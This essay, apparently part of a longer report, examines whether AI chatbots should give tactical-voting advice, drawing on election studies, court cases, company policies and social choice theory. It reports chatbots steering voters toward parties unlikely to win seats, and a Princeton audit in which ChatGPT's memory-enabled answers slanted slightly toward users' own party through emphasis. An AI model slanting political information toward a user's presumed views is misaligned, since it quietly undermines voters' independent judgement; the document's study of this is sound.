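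The gaps in strategic voting are much smaller than the gaps in turnout. Eggers and Vivyan estimate that young voters waste about 3.3 per cent more of their votes than old voters by failing to vote strategically, and poor voters about 2.3 per cent more than rich ones. In 2015 the gaps in turnout were about 34 points by age and 14 by income. A government worried about unequal influence should start with turnout. Still, chatbot advice is cheap to provide, and denying it to young and poor voters, who already have less influence, would be a strange policy.

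Free advice narrows a gap only if the people who are behind use it more. Suppose that, among voters whom a tactical vote would help, 10 per cent of those under 30 ask a chatbot but only 3 per cent of those over 60 do. Suppose also that the advice is always right, that everyone who asks follows it, and that those who ask are otherwise typical of their age group. The age gap in the table's first column then shrinks from nine points to about four. But if 10 per cent of high-income voters ask and only 3 per cent of low-income voters do, the income gap grows from six points to about ten.

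Younger adults used chatbots for election information more than older ones in the American and Dutch surveys, which is encouraging. The evidence on income and education is less clear. Erikson notes that voting advice applications mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, and hopes that chatbots will reach a wider group because so many people use them for other purposes. That is plausible, but people who follow politics may also be the most likely to ask a chatbot about tactical voting.

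Lack of information may not be why young people vote less tactically. When Eggers and Vivyan allowed for how well informed people were, the gaps by age and income stayed about the same. The age gap shrank only when they allowed for attitudes, such as whether people thought a vote for a small party was wasted. Some young voters seem to know that their candidate will lose and vote for them anyway, perhaps to build up the party for later elections. An adviser who serves these voters' goals should tell them to carry on. Neither information nor attitudes explained the income gap, so it is hard to say whether advice would close it.

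Eggers and Vivyan think their results weaken the case for praising tactical voting and strengthen the case for electoral systems that reward it less. But a voter who asks for help a month before an election will have to vote under the existing system.

### Hungary and the missing odds

Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026 shows why it isn't neutral for a chatbot to avoid tactics by matching voters to parties and never mentioning the parties' chances.

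The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a Berlin-based campaign group, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini about three weeks before the Hungarian vote (*Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?*, 2026). Its researchers took five political profiles from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, each copying one party's positions. They gave each profile to each chatbot twenty times, asking ten times for voting advice and ten times for percentage matches, which produced 200 answers. The preliminary results cover two profiles, those of Fidesz, which had governed for sixteen years, and Tisza, its main challenger.

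When the imaginary Tisza voter asked for advice, ChatGPT never recommended Tisza and mentioned it in only two of ten answers. In five, it named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match, although DK consistently polled too low to have a significant chance of reaching the 5 per cent threshold for party-list seats. Gemini picked out Tisza once and mentioned it seven times. For the imaginary Fidesz voter, Gemini picked out Fidesz every time and ChatGPT did so half the time. When asked for percentages, ChatGPT never gave Tisza a score, though it gave scores to parties that weren't running.

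Tisza then won the election with a two-thirds majority. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* does not claim that the chatbots' errors affected the outcome, and a majority that large makes it very unlikely that they decided it.

The chatbots failed to match the profile to Tisza, even though it copied Tisza's own positions. They also left out the parties' chances. Their answers rarely mentioned strategic voting, and Simon adds that they gave almost no attention to local contests or possible coalitions. The advice looked as if it was only about policy, but it sent an opposition voter towards a list vote for DK, which would probably elect nobody. Even with the wrong match, the chatbots could have warned the user of this in one sentence about the threshold.

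Voting advice that takes account of each party's chances of winning isn't neutral either, because it helps parties that already lead in the polls. The best guide is therefore what the voter wants. Someone who asks whom to vote for may want to know which party is closest to her views or which vote would do most to advance them. An assistant can ask her which she means, or give both answers and label them.

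Simon concludes instead that AI companies shouldn't give personal voting advice until it meets high standards of accuracy, transparency and consistency. This position has some merit. In every answer to the Tisza voter who asked for advice, ChatGPT discussed parties that weren't running, and a chatbot that gets the ballot wrong can't give good tactical advice. But ten answers per prompt from the free versions of two chatbots show only how those products did in March 2026, not that advising voters is wrong when the facts are right.

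### Vote swapping in an American court

American courts have considered websites that went well beyond advice. In October 2000 William Cody set up voteswap2000.com, which put Nader supporters in closely contested states in touch with Gore supporters in safe states. Each pair could agree by email to vote for each other's candidate. Gore would gain a vote where it might matter, and Nader's national total would stay the same. Nader supporters could therefore avoid much of what tactical voters usually give up, because his party could still reach the 5 per cent it needed for funding. A second site, votexchange2000.com, offered similar swaps to supporters of any third party.

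Cody's site matched 5,041 people in its first few days. On 30 October Bill Jones, California's secretary of state, sent its owners a letter saying they were engaged in criminal activity and threatening to prosecute them. They switched off their matching system at once, and the owners of the other site switched off theirs when they heard about the letter. Nobody knows how many matched voters kept their promises, because the ballot is secret.

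The owners and two would-be swappers sued. Almost seven years later, in *Porter v. Bowen*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that Jones had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Fisher, 2007). The court found that the Constitution protected the matching systems, the emails and the swaps themselves.

Fisher rejected California's comparison of vote swapping to vote buying because no money changed hands and a swapper could gain only a slightly better chance of the result she wanted. The state also said it had to prevent fraud, a serious concern because people could lie about where they lived or swap the same vote several times. But it had no evidence that anyone had done so, and it hadn't shown that milder measures, such as stronger warnings or identity checks, would fail.

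Finally, the state argued that swaps subverted the Electoral College, in which almost every state gives all its presidential electors to the candidate with the most votes there. Fisher answered with the example of a state with 49 per cent for Bush, 48 for Gore and 3 for Nader, where all the Nader supporters prefer Gore to Bush. Without swaps, Bush wins. If all the Nader supporters swap, Gore wins by 51 to 49. Either way, the electors go to the candidate with the most votes in that state, so the system works as it did before.

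Ordinary tactical advice looks like an easier case than vote swapping, because a voter who asks a chatbot how to stop a candidate makes no bargain with anyone and has no partner who might cheat her. An American version of Brazil's ban would therefore face serious legal obstacles in the nine western states where the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts.

However, the ruling dealt only with a complete shutdown of the matching systems, and the judges expressed no view on milder rules such as identity checks. They also found that Jones did not have to pay damages, because the law had been unclear in 2000. Officials in Oregon and Minnesota had read their states' laws as Jones read California's, while those in Maine, Michigan and Nebraska had not. The websites expressed their owners' own political views, so the case doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answer counts as protected speech, or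 whose speech it would be. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so AI companies are free to have their chatbots refuse to advise on tactical voting.

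## The case for explaining without recommending

An assistant can help with a tactical vote without recommending a candidate. It can explain how the voting rule works, report the polls and how wrong they might be, and show what each ballot would do in a close race. It should leave the choice to the voter because the best vote depends partly on how much she prefers one candidate to another and how she would feel about abandoning her favourite, which only she knows.

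### A reply in a three-way race

Suppose a voter in a plurality election likes Cole best, could live with Birch and dreads Ash. She asks a chatbot whether she should vote for Birch. A reply that explains without recommending might read:

> The candidate with the most votes wins here, even without a majority. The only recent local poll has Ash on 37 per cent, Birch on 32 and Cole on 27. Local polls are often wrong by five points or more, so Birch is probably ahead of Cole, but not certainly. Your vote can change the winner only if the top two candidates are almost tied. If Ash and Birch are almost tied for first, a vote for Birch could keep Ash out and a vote for Cole couldn't. If Ash and Cole are, a vote for Cole could keep Ash out and a vote for Birch couldn't. If Birch and Cole are, a vote for Birch could stop Cole, your favourite, from winning. On this poll, a tie between Ash and Birch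 is the most likely of the three. If Ash wins easily, a vote for Cole will still add to Cole's total. Your choice depends on how much better than Ash you think Birch is, and how much you'd mind not voting for Cole.

Some arithmetic, of the kind Eggers and Vivyan used for British voters, shows how much depends on her feelings. Say she rates Cole at 10, Ash at 0 and Birch at b, somewhere in between. Write P(AB) for the chance that Ash and Birch nearly tie for first place, and likewise for the other pairs. Then:

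gain from switching to Birch = P(AB) × b − P(AC) × 10 − 2 × P(BC) × (10 − b)

The last term is doubled because switching takes a vote from Cole and gives one to Birch. If each candidate's final share varies around the poll with a standard deviation of five points, and the errors are independent (a simplification), the chances of the three kinds of tie are in a ratio of about 8 to 2 to 1. The gain from switching is then positive if b is above about 4. A voter who rates Birch at 7 should therefore switch and one who rates Birch at 2 should stay with Cole, even if both get the same reply.

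### When explaining becomes recommending

Now suppose the poll has Ash on 45 per cent, Birch on 42 and Cole on 9. A tie involving Cole is practically impossible, so switching to Birch helps for almost any b above zero. Birch is then the best vote for every Cole supporter who prefers Birch to Ash and cares only about who wins, and a chatbot that explains the scenarios honestly has in effect told them so.

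The difference between explaining and recommending is large in a close three-way race and small when the voter's favourite has no chance. Even then, some difference remains, because some voters still want to be counted for Cole, and because an explanation is easier to check than a candidate's name given without reasons.

A harder problem is that an assistant can steer people by choosing what to explain. If the example reply left out the possible tie between Birch and Cole, it would look just as neutral but push more people towards Birch.

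There is some evidence that AI assistants slant answers through what they emphasise. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers asked 160 ChatGPT users in five states to put the same election questions to their own accounts in the last days before the midterms, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which didn't know which answers were personalised, rated them for partisan slant. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. But with memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, because their sources and tone were much the same.

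The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary. But in tactical advice, a similar tendency could make a user's favourite look stronger than it is in the polls, and she would have no reason to suspect it. An assistant that explains without recommending therefore needs a fixed list of things to cover, including the scenarios that count against the obvious tactical vote.

### One reply, a thousand voters

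Unlike a friend giving tactical advice to one person, a company that trains a chatbot decides what to tell everyone who asks. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and character the company wants Claude to have, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond to requests in general as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people write to it. It suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and looking for the best reply to all of them. Its example is a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, which most people ask out of curiosity or for safety.

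Applying this to elections is an inference, but a natural one. If 1,000 Cole supporters ask about the first poll, 600 of them might rate Birch above 4 and 400 below. A chatbot that told them all to vote for Birch would misadvise 400 people, and one that told them all to stay with Cole would misadvise 600. An explanation could help all 1,000, provided they applied it correctly.

The chatbot could also ask each voter how she feels about Birch and then recommend a vote, so the argument counts only against giving everyone the same recommendation. The case against personal recommendations needs a different reason, such as the risk that one bad forecast misleads many people at once. An explanation that gives the poll and its likely error at least shows voters where the advice might be wrong.

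Refusing all 1,000 people is a policy too, and Anthropic writes that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

The argument also depends on everyone who asks getting the same reply, and the Princeton audit shows that this is only roughly true. A voter who has told the chatbot that she can barely stand Birch should hear more about the case for staying with Cole, but it is much harder to justify giving a voter a different forecast because her past conversations suggest that she is a Democrat.

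### What the companies have written

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's statement on the 2026 elections mentions tactical voting, nor do the parts of Claude's constitution on honesty, harm and politics. Any account of how the companies would want their models to answer the Cole supporter is therefore an inference.

Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information, avoid unsolicited political opinions, and keep its own views on issues such as abortion to itself. But a voter who asks about tactical voting is asking for an answer, mostly about each candidate's chances of winning, so the honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution for Claude seem more relevant. Under those rules, Claude should volunteer information the user would want. It should not mislead through selective emphasis or give deliberately vague answers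 to avoid controversy, which the constitution calls "epistemic cowardice".

Together these rules support a reply like the example, which gives the odds plainly and doesn't praise or criticise anyone. But they don't clearly forbid Claude from also telling a voter who rates Birch at 7 that Birch is the better bet. The constitution lets Claude answer within a framework that is clear from context, as when it explains what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot. A voter's stated goal could be such a framework. In Los Angeles, Claude did advise a voter, Mia Taylor, to vote for Karen Bass.

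Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that answers should help people "reach their own conclusions". It reports that two Claude models scored 95 and 96 per cent on a test of political even-handedness, which measures how consistently and thoughtfully a model engages with prompts from different political viewpoints. A model could do well on this test and still be bad at judging which candidates can win. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), an earlier round also considered how often models refused to answer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude.

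On 29 October 2026, five days before the midterms, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email.

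For a Cole supporter, this seems to mean that ChatGPT may mention Cole's poor chances without being asked, but shouldn't assume that she will want to switch. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) supports the first point. It describes ChatGPT as objective by default "with the user in control", and as designed not to conceal relevant facts in order to nudge people. Cole's chances are surely relevant to someone deciding whether to vote for Cole.

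Google was more restrictive, at least in 2024, when it limited the kinds of election questions that Gemini would answer. In 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer still listed Gemini among the chatbots whose developers train them to avoid political questions that could expose biases. But any remaining limits are loose, since Gemini ranked candidates in most of its answers in ITS Rio's tests.

Practice doesn't always match policy elsewhere either. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

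The companies have also done less to secure good forecasts than good information about how to vote. OpenAI takes registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation, and vote counts from the Associated Press once the polls close. Claude directs Americans to a Democracy Works site for similar details. Neither company names a comparable source for opinion polls, so a chatbot has to find them on the web. In Anthropic's tests on midterm questions, two Claude models searched the web 92 and 95 per cent of the time. Without a search, a model may be relying on polls from before its training ended. Outdated information is a much more serious problem for a question about who is in second place than for one about how Congress works.

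### An absence of a position?

Andy Hall, a Stanford political scientist who also advises Meta, thinks the AI companies are too timid. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, he describes asking GPT-5.4 how to vote in a Florida congressional election. It declined to recommend anyone, explained what was on the ballot, and offered to compare the parties' positions with his values. Hall calls this response thoughtful and better than what models did a year earlier. But he found that the model repeated what candidates said about themselves without checking it. He calls it "an absence of a position" to refuse to recommend while leaving the user to sort out the claims.

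The criticism applies to a chatbot that lists three polls without interpreting them. It applies less to the example reply, which risks being wrong about the facts by saying that Birch is probably ahead of Cole and that the most likely tie is between Ash and Birch.

Hall proposes four principles for an AI adviser, and they suit tactical questions well. The adviser should rely on the user's stated values, without guessing at others. It should check candidates' claims independently, which in a tactical race means testing a leaflet's claim that only one party can win locally. It should separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, and it should admit what it doesn't know. Hall wants the adviser to use these principles to tell voters which candidate delivers what they care about, but an assistant could follow all four and still leave that judgment to the voter.

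### What voting advice applications leave out

Voting advice applications have given millions of people a kind of recommendation without causing much alarm, partly because anyone can check how they work. Wahl-O-Mat, the German counterpart of StemWijzer, had more than 21 million users in 2021. Users say whether they agree with a few dozen policy statements, and the tool compares their answers with each party's. A party earns two points when its answer matches the user's, one when only one of the two answers is neutral, and none when the answers are opposite. Statements the user marks as important count double. Developers of such tools usually determine parties' positions by combining the parties' own answers with expert judgement.

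That formula does not include a party's chances of winning seats. This omission matters more in Germany, which has a 5 per cent threshold, than in the Netherlands.

The tools have good reasons to leave viability out. A party's chance of reaching 5 per cent changes with every poll, and its leaders will dispute any estimate that looks bad for them, whereas its position on motorway speed limits rarely changes during a campaign and can be confirmed with the party. The tools also need the parties' cooperation, and a party would have little reason to fill in a questionnaire for a site that then rates its chances as hopeless. If many people use the tool, a low estimate may also help bring about the result it predicts.

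A public body that published such estimates might be sued. In May 2019 judges in Cologne ordered the government agency that runs Wahl-O-Mat to stop offering it in its existing form, because users could compare themselves with only eight parties at a time. The judges thought this put small parties at a disadvantage. The agency settled with Volt, the small party that had sued, and the tool soon went back online. If a limit on how many parties users could compare was enough to stop the tool, a warning that Volt was likely to miss the threshold would surely have brought a complaint.

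Developers have reason to include viability because users may take the top match as advice on how to vote, as the name of these tools suggests. They could fold it into the score or show it separately. Suppose a user agrees 80 per cent with a party polling at 3 per cent and 74 per cent with a party polling at 20. If the tool multiplied each match by the party's chance of winning seats, the first party would fall far down the list and the user wouldn't know why. If it instead showed the 80 per cent match with a note that the party has polled below the electoral threshold all month, the user could decide whether six points of agreement were worth the risk. The separate note is the better design, and chatbots could easily copy it.

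### Do explanations help voters?

Explaining without recommending depends on voters being able to use an explanation, and two sets of experiments suggest that chatbots are at least good at giving one.

*BallotBot*, by the economists Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested a chatbot that answered questions about three California ballot measures using only the official voter guide. In October 2024 the researchers randomly gave 1,463 people either the chatbot or the guide itself, then quizzed them. Those with the chatbot did 18 per cent better on in-depth questions and were about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. The chatbot made no difference on basic questions. A week later, when both groups took a similar quiz without help, their average scores were the same. The researchers found no clear effect on how people voted, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

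Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and her colleagues built a deliberately neutral chatbot that discussed the parties' positions with nearly 2,900 American voters under 35 who supported no party. Macdonald (2026) reports that the voters' knowledge of where the parties stood rose by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and 4 points on others. Their party preferences and voting intentions barely changed.

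In both projects, a chatbot informed people without noticeably steering them. The lack of a lasting effect matters little to someone who fills in her ballot with the chat open, as Robert Siebelink did in California. But neither project tested tactical advice. Californians vote yes or no on each ballot measure, so they gain nothing from an insincere vote, and Sevi's chatbot dealt with the parties' positions. Remembering where a party stands on rent control is easier than working out which of three possible ties matters most. Some voters would probably still not know what to do after reading the example reply, and they may be the ones who most needed help. For them the chatbot could add one conditional sentence: "If stopping Ash matters most to you, Birch is the better bet on this poll." That is very close to a recommendation, and Brazil's ban would probably cover it, but the voter still has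 to decide whether the condition applies to her.

### A default for each voting rule

The assistant could also adjust how much it says about tactics to the voting rule. Under ranked-choice voting, it would tell people to rank the candidates in their true order and stop only when they have no preference among the rest. It would bring up viability under plurality, where a sincere vote can easily be wasted, and also in top-two primaries and where parties face a threshold. In each case, voters could ask for more.

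This approach requires fewer forecasts. Advice to rank candidates sincerely doesn't depend on polls, so the assistant can't slant it by choosing a favorable one, and the advice treats small and large parties alike. The default is also easy to apply evenly, because it depends on the election and not on who is asking. The same voter may need both versions on one day, as in November 2022, when people in Maine elected their governor by plurality and their members of Congress by ranked choice.

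However, the assistant should not say that ranking a favourite first can never backfire, because the favourite can knock out a compromise candidate and then lose. By default, it should say that a sincere ranking is usually the best choice and that exceptions are hard to predict. If a voter asks whether her race might be an exception, the assistant should go through the scenarios as it would under plurality.

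Limits on the number of rankings are a more ordinary complication. New York City lets voters rank up to five candidates in its primaries. If a voter's five favourites all have little support, her ballot may not count in the final round. She can avoid this by ranking her preferred front-runner fifth. Strictly speaking, that is a tactical vote, because it leaves out her true fifth choice, but she gives up very little. An assistant that told her only to rank sincerely would leave out the most useful information it could give her.

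## What the theorems say about tactical voting

An assistant that tells people to rank candidates in their true order of preference is usually but not always right. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, explains why no reform can remove every exception and helps show how much the exceptions matter to a voter.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Satterthwaite and the philosopher Allan Gibbard independently proved the central result in the 1970s. It concerns manipulable rules, meaning rules under which some voter, in some situation, does better with an insincere ballot. The theorem applies to any voting rule that meets four conditions:

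- Each voter submits a ranking of the candidates, and the rule accepts every possible ranking.
- The ballots alone determine a single winner. Chance plays no part, so the rule must settle ties in some fixed way.
- At least three candidates can win, in the sense that for each of them some set of ballots would elect that candidate.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter who always gets her first choice among those candidates, however everyone else votes.

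Every rule that meets all four conditions is manipulable.

Replacing rankings with scores or ticks doesn't rule out tactical voting. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that no voting system, whatever form its ballots take, can guarantee every voter a "dominant" ballot unless it has a dictator or only two possible outcomes. A ballot is dominant for a voter if no other ballot would serve her better, whatever the other voters do.

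### One vote in a hundred

Ranked-choice voting meets the four conditions, so it must sometimes reward an insincere ballot. Suppose 100 voters choose between a left-wing candidate, L, a centrist, C, and a right-wing candidate, R.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | L | C | R |
| 16 | C | L | R |
| 14 | C | R | L |
| 31 | R | C | L |

If everyone votes sincerely, C has the fewest first choices, 30, and is eliminated. Of C's ballots, 16 move to L and 14 to R, and L beats R by 55 to 45.

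Now suppose one of R's supporters ranks C first and R second. C then has 31 first choices and R has 30, so R drops out. R's 30 remaining supporters all rank C second, and C beats L by 61 to 39. The voter prefers C to L, so she has gained by compromising.

Her switch changed the gap between C and R by two votes. If C had started three votes behind, she could not have changed the result alone.

Ranking C first could also have given her a worse result, because R might have beaten L. Suppose her ballot decides whether C or R reaches the last round against L, where C would certainly win and R would win with probability p. If she rates R at 10, C at 6 and L at 0, getting R into the last round is worth 10p to her and getting C there is worth 6. She should rank C first only if R's chance against L is below 60 per cent.

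### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts from a voting rule under which nobody can ever gain by voting insincerely, and shows that the rule must have a dictator. The following sketch uses three candidates, Ash, Birch and Cole.

Suppose Ash wins, and one voter then changes her ballot without moving any candidate from below Ash to above Ash. Ash must still win. Suppose Birch won instead. If the voter's original ballot ranked Birch above Ash, she would have gained by submitting the new ballot in place of her true one. If it ranked Birch below Ash, the new ballot does too, so a voter whose true ranking was the new one would gain by submitting the original. The starting assumption rules out both cases.

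Two things follow. A candidate whom everyone ranks first must win, and a candidate can't win if everyone prefers some other candidate.

Now suppose everyone ranks Ash first and Birch last, so Ash wins. We then move Birch to the top of each ballot, one ballot at a time. By the end everyone ranks Birch first and Birch wins, so at some point changing one voter's ballot changes the winner from Ash to Birch. We'll call that voter Dana.

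So far Dana has decided only one close contest, but because there is a third candidate, she must be a dictator. We can rearrange the other ballots in small steps, using the assumption at each one, until Dana ranks Ash first, everyone else ranks Cole first, Birch second and Ash last, and Ash still wins. At the last step, only Birch could replace Ash as the winner, and Birch can't win because everyone prefers Cole to Birch.

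If Ash wins even then, Ash wins whenever Dana ranks Ash first. By the same argument, each of the other candidates has a voter who can make them win by ranking them first. That voter must be Dana in every case, because two different voters with this power could force different candidates to win the same election. This step of the proof doesn't work with only two candidates, because it needs Cole to keep Birch from winning.

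### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees at least one situation in which a voter gets a result she prefers by casting an insincere ballot. It does not establish how often such situations arise, how much the voter gains, or whether she could recognise one.

Opportunities for a single voter to benefit from tactical voting are rare in a large election. Suppose a million people vote, and the forecast has candidates C and R tied in the contest to avoid last place, with a standard deviation of 40,000 votes in the gap between them. The chance that one person's switch from R to C decides which of them is eliminated is then about 1 in 50,000. If the forecast puts R 80,000 votes ahead, the chance is about 1 in 370,000.

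Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* describes a proof that, for a very large class of voting rules and under some assumptions about how votes are distributed, the chance that one voter can change the result tends to zero as the electorate grows. A group much larger than the square root of the number of voters usually can change it.

These odds are a poor reason to ignore tactics, because a sincere vote is just as unlikely to change the result.

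The theorem uses only rankings, so it does not measure how much a voter gains by voting tactically. It also does not distinguish between more and less vulnerable rules. Most comparisons of rules count the opportunities for groups of voters to gain by voting tactically together, and ranked-choice voting does well on that measure. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) compared eight rules using simulated elections and American survey data, and found that ranked-choice voting was the least vulnerable.

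Real voters have only polls to go on, but even a voter who knows only roughly what others will do can sometimes expect a better result from an insincere ballot. *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote* (Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof of this by McLennan.

### Rules that never reward insincerity

A voting system can avoid the theorem's conclusion by breaking one of its conditions, and there are three well-known ways to do so.

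The simplest way to remove the incentive for tactical voting is to have only two candidates. Under majority rule, a vote for the candidate you like less can only help that candidate, so voters don't need tactical advice in a two-candidate race, such as the final vote after a top-two primary.

Another way to rule out tactical voting is to limit the preferences voters may have. Preferences are "single-peaked" if the candidates stand in an agreed order, such as left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. The median rule lines up the voters by their favourites and elects the favourite of the voter in the middle. A voter whose favourite is to the right of the winner can't change the result by claiming to be further right, and claiming to be on the left can only move the result further from her favourite.

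The 100 voters in the example have single-peaked preferences on a left–right line. From left to right, 39 support L, 30 support C and 31 support R, so the two middle voters both favour C. The median rule therefore elects C, who is also the Condorcet winner, meaning C would beat each other candidate head-to-head. Ranked-choice voting elects L from the same ballots and gives an R supporter a reason to compromise by ranking C first. Single-peaked preferences therefore make tactical voting useless only if the voting rule takes advantage of them.

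Real voters' preferences don't always fit such a line. A voter might rank an outspoken left-winger first, an outspoken right-winger second and the cautious centrist last. Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting that ballot as invalid would just force the voter to submit an insincere one. Someone would also have to decide officially where each candidate stands.

The remaining way to remove the incentive for tactical voting is to let chance help pick the winner. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives two examples. In one, officials put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and elect its first choice. In the other, they draw the names of two candidates and use everyone's ballots to choose between them by majority vote. Voters have no reason to be insincere in either case. In the first, a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins.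 In the second, the ballots decide only between two candidates, so a voter can't gain by ranking the less preferred one higher.

With the 100 voters above, drawing a ballot gives L a 39 per cent chance of winning, C 30 per cent and R 31 per cent. Drawing a pair of candidates elects C two times in three, because C beats both rivals. L wins the other third of the time, when the pair is L and R.

Gibbard proved that any voting scheme that uses chance and never rewards an insincere ranking must be a random mixture of two kinds of rule, those in which only one voter's ballot counts and those in which only two candidates can win. He calls these schemes unattractive. If there are three or more candidates and the scheme must also never elect someone whom every voter ranks below another candidate, the only option left is to pick a voter at random and elect that voter's first choice. A city could hardly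 elect its mayor that way, so ordinary elections have to leave room for tactical voting.

### How extra votes can sink a candidate

Under ranked-choice voting, a winning candidate can lose if some voters move that candidate up their ballots and change nothing else, although people usually assume that a higher ranking can only help. A voting rule under which this cannot happen, such as plurality, is called "monotonic."

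L can lose this election by gaining supporters. With the sincere ballots, L beats R in the last round. If two of R's supporters came to prefer L and moved L from last place to first, L would have 41 first choices, C would have 30 and R would have 29. R would then drop out instead of C, all 29 of R's ballots would move to C, and C would beat L by 59 to 41.

This happens because when L gains a first choice, another candidate loses one. Here R lost the votes, so L faced C, whom L couldn't beat, instead of R, whom L could. Gaining two voters from C instead would not have hurt L.

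The push-over tactic exploits this failure. If L starts with 41 votes, C wins. But if the two newest L supporters insincerely rank R first, C is eliminated and L wins. An assistant would need to know the order of elimination almost to the vote before it could recommend this.

### What a second choice can't do

Under ranked-choice voting, nothing a voter writes lower on her ballot can hurt a candidate she has ranked higher, a property called "later-no-harm." An R supporter can therefore rank C second at no risk to R. This is a good reason for the common advice to rank every candidate you have an opinion about.

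But later-no-harm doesn't prove that a voter should rank her favourite first. It means that her lower rankings can't hurt R, but in the example, ranking R first helped to eliminate C, who was lower on her ballot, and L won. With more candidates, the same thing can happen further down the ballot, because once her favourite is eliminated, her ballot counts for her second choice.

Satisfying later-no-harm also has a drawback. C would beat L by 61 to 39 and R by 69 to 31, but ranked-choice voting eliminates C first because the fewest voters rank C first. A rule that always elected the Condorcet winner would elect C. But as Green-Armytage notes, such rules can't satisfy later-no-harm, and they must sometimes reward burying, which ranked-choice voting never does.

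Carrasco and colleagues argue that simply telling voters to be sincere is misleading under any rule without a dictator. They want voters to have strategic advice that is both simple and accurate. They also think voters can ignore tactics until only three candidates remain. To vote tactically in an earlier round, voters would have to foresee who would be left after either of two eliminations, and polls are rarely good enough for that.

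The argument suggests a simple exception an assistant could add to the usual advice. A voter should consider ranking her second choice first if her favourite is likely to reach the last two and lose to someone she dislikes, and her second choice would probably win instead. Everyone else can rank sincerely without losing much.

### Searching for the tactical ballot

*The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) suggests that even when tactical ballots exist, they may be too hard to find, and that this might protect elections. It considers a voter who knows every other ballot and wants to find out whether any ballot she could cast would elect a particular candidate.

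Under many voting rules, a voter who knows how everyone else will vote can quickly find out whether any ballot would make a given candidate win. She ranks that candidate first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking the first. If she reaches a place that no remaining candidate can fill, no ballot will work.

In 1991 John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that the question is much harder under the single transferable vote, the family of rules that includes single-winner ranked-choice voting. Saving one candidate for a round can change who drops out in every later round. They showed that the problem is NP-hard as the number of candidates grows. Unless a long list of famously difficult problems all have fast solutions, the time any method needs in the worst cases grows faster than any fixed power of the number of candidates.

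This does little to protect an election with few candidates. With five, there are only 120 full rankings, so a computer can count the votes once for each and keep the best result. Checking every ranking becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows, but Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, give a faster method.

Their program simulates the count round by round. In most rounds the voter's ballot can't save the candidate in last place, so the program follows only one path. When it can, the program follows two, one in which she saves the candidate and one in which she doesn't. Once her ballot supports a candidate, it stays with that candidate until they drop out, which limits the number of branches. In the worst case, the program's work is multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of candidates. The table compares this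 factor with the number of full rankings.

| Candidates | Full rankings | Worst-case factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 123 |
| 20 | about 2.4 quintillion | about 15,000 |

The worst cases also seem to be rare. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested elections with several patterns of votes, including real ones. In almost all of them, it was easy either to find a ballot that would let one voter change the result or to prove that none existed. Carrasco and colleagues add that in a large election a single vote will almost never matter in more than one round, which makes the problem even simpler.

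Campaigns face a related problem when they look for the fewest added votes that would change a result. In *Optimal Strategies in Ranked-Choice Voting*, Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024) analyzed a poll with 13 candidates for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination. By first removing candidates who couldn't affect the answer and elimination orders that couldn't occur, they cut the search from an estimated 1,186 days to 21 seconds on a laptop.

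All these searches start from known ballots, or from a poll treated as exact, but real voters have only a forecast. Conitzer and colleagues show that uncertainty can make the problem hard again, even with few candidates, though this too is a worst-case result. An assistant doesn't need a perfect answer, so it could generate several thousand plausible electorates from the polls, note which candidates come close to a tie in each, and see which of the 120 ballots does best on average. Poll quality would then limit its advice much more than computation would.

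Conitzer and colleagues, writing about software agents years before voters could consult chatbots, also observed that an expert needs to design a strategic voting program only once. Anyone can then copy it for large numbers of users, including people who know nothing about tactics. Computational difficulty might discourage a voter working by hand, but it doesn't protect an election from a program that millions of people share.

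### Programs that vote tactically for people

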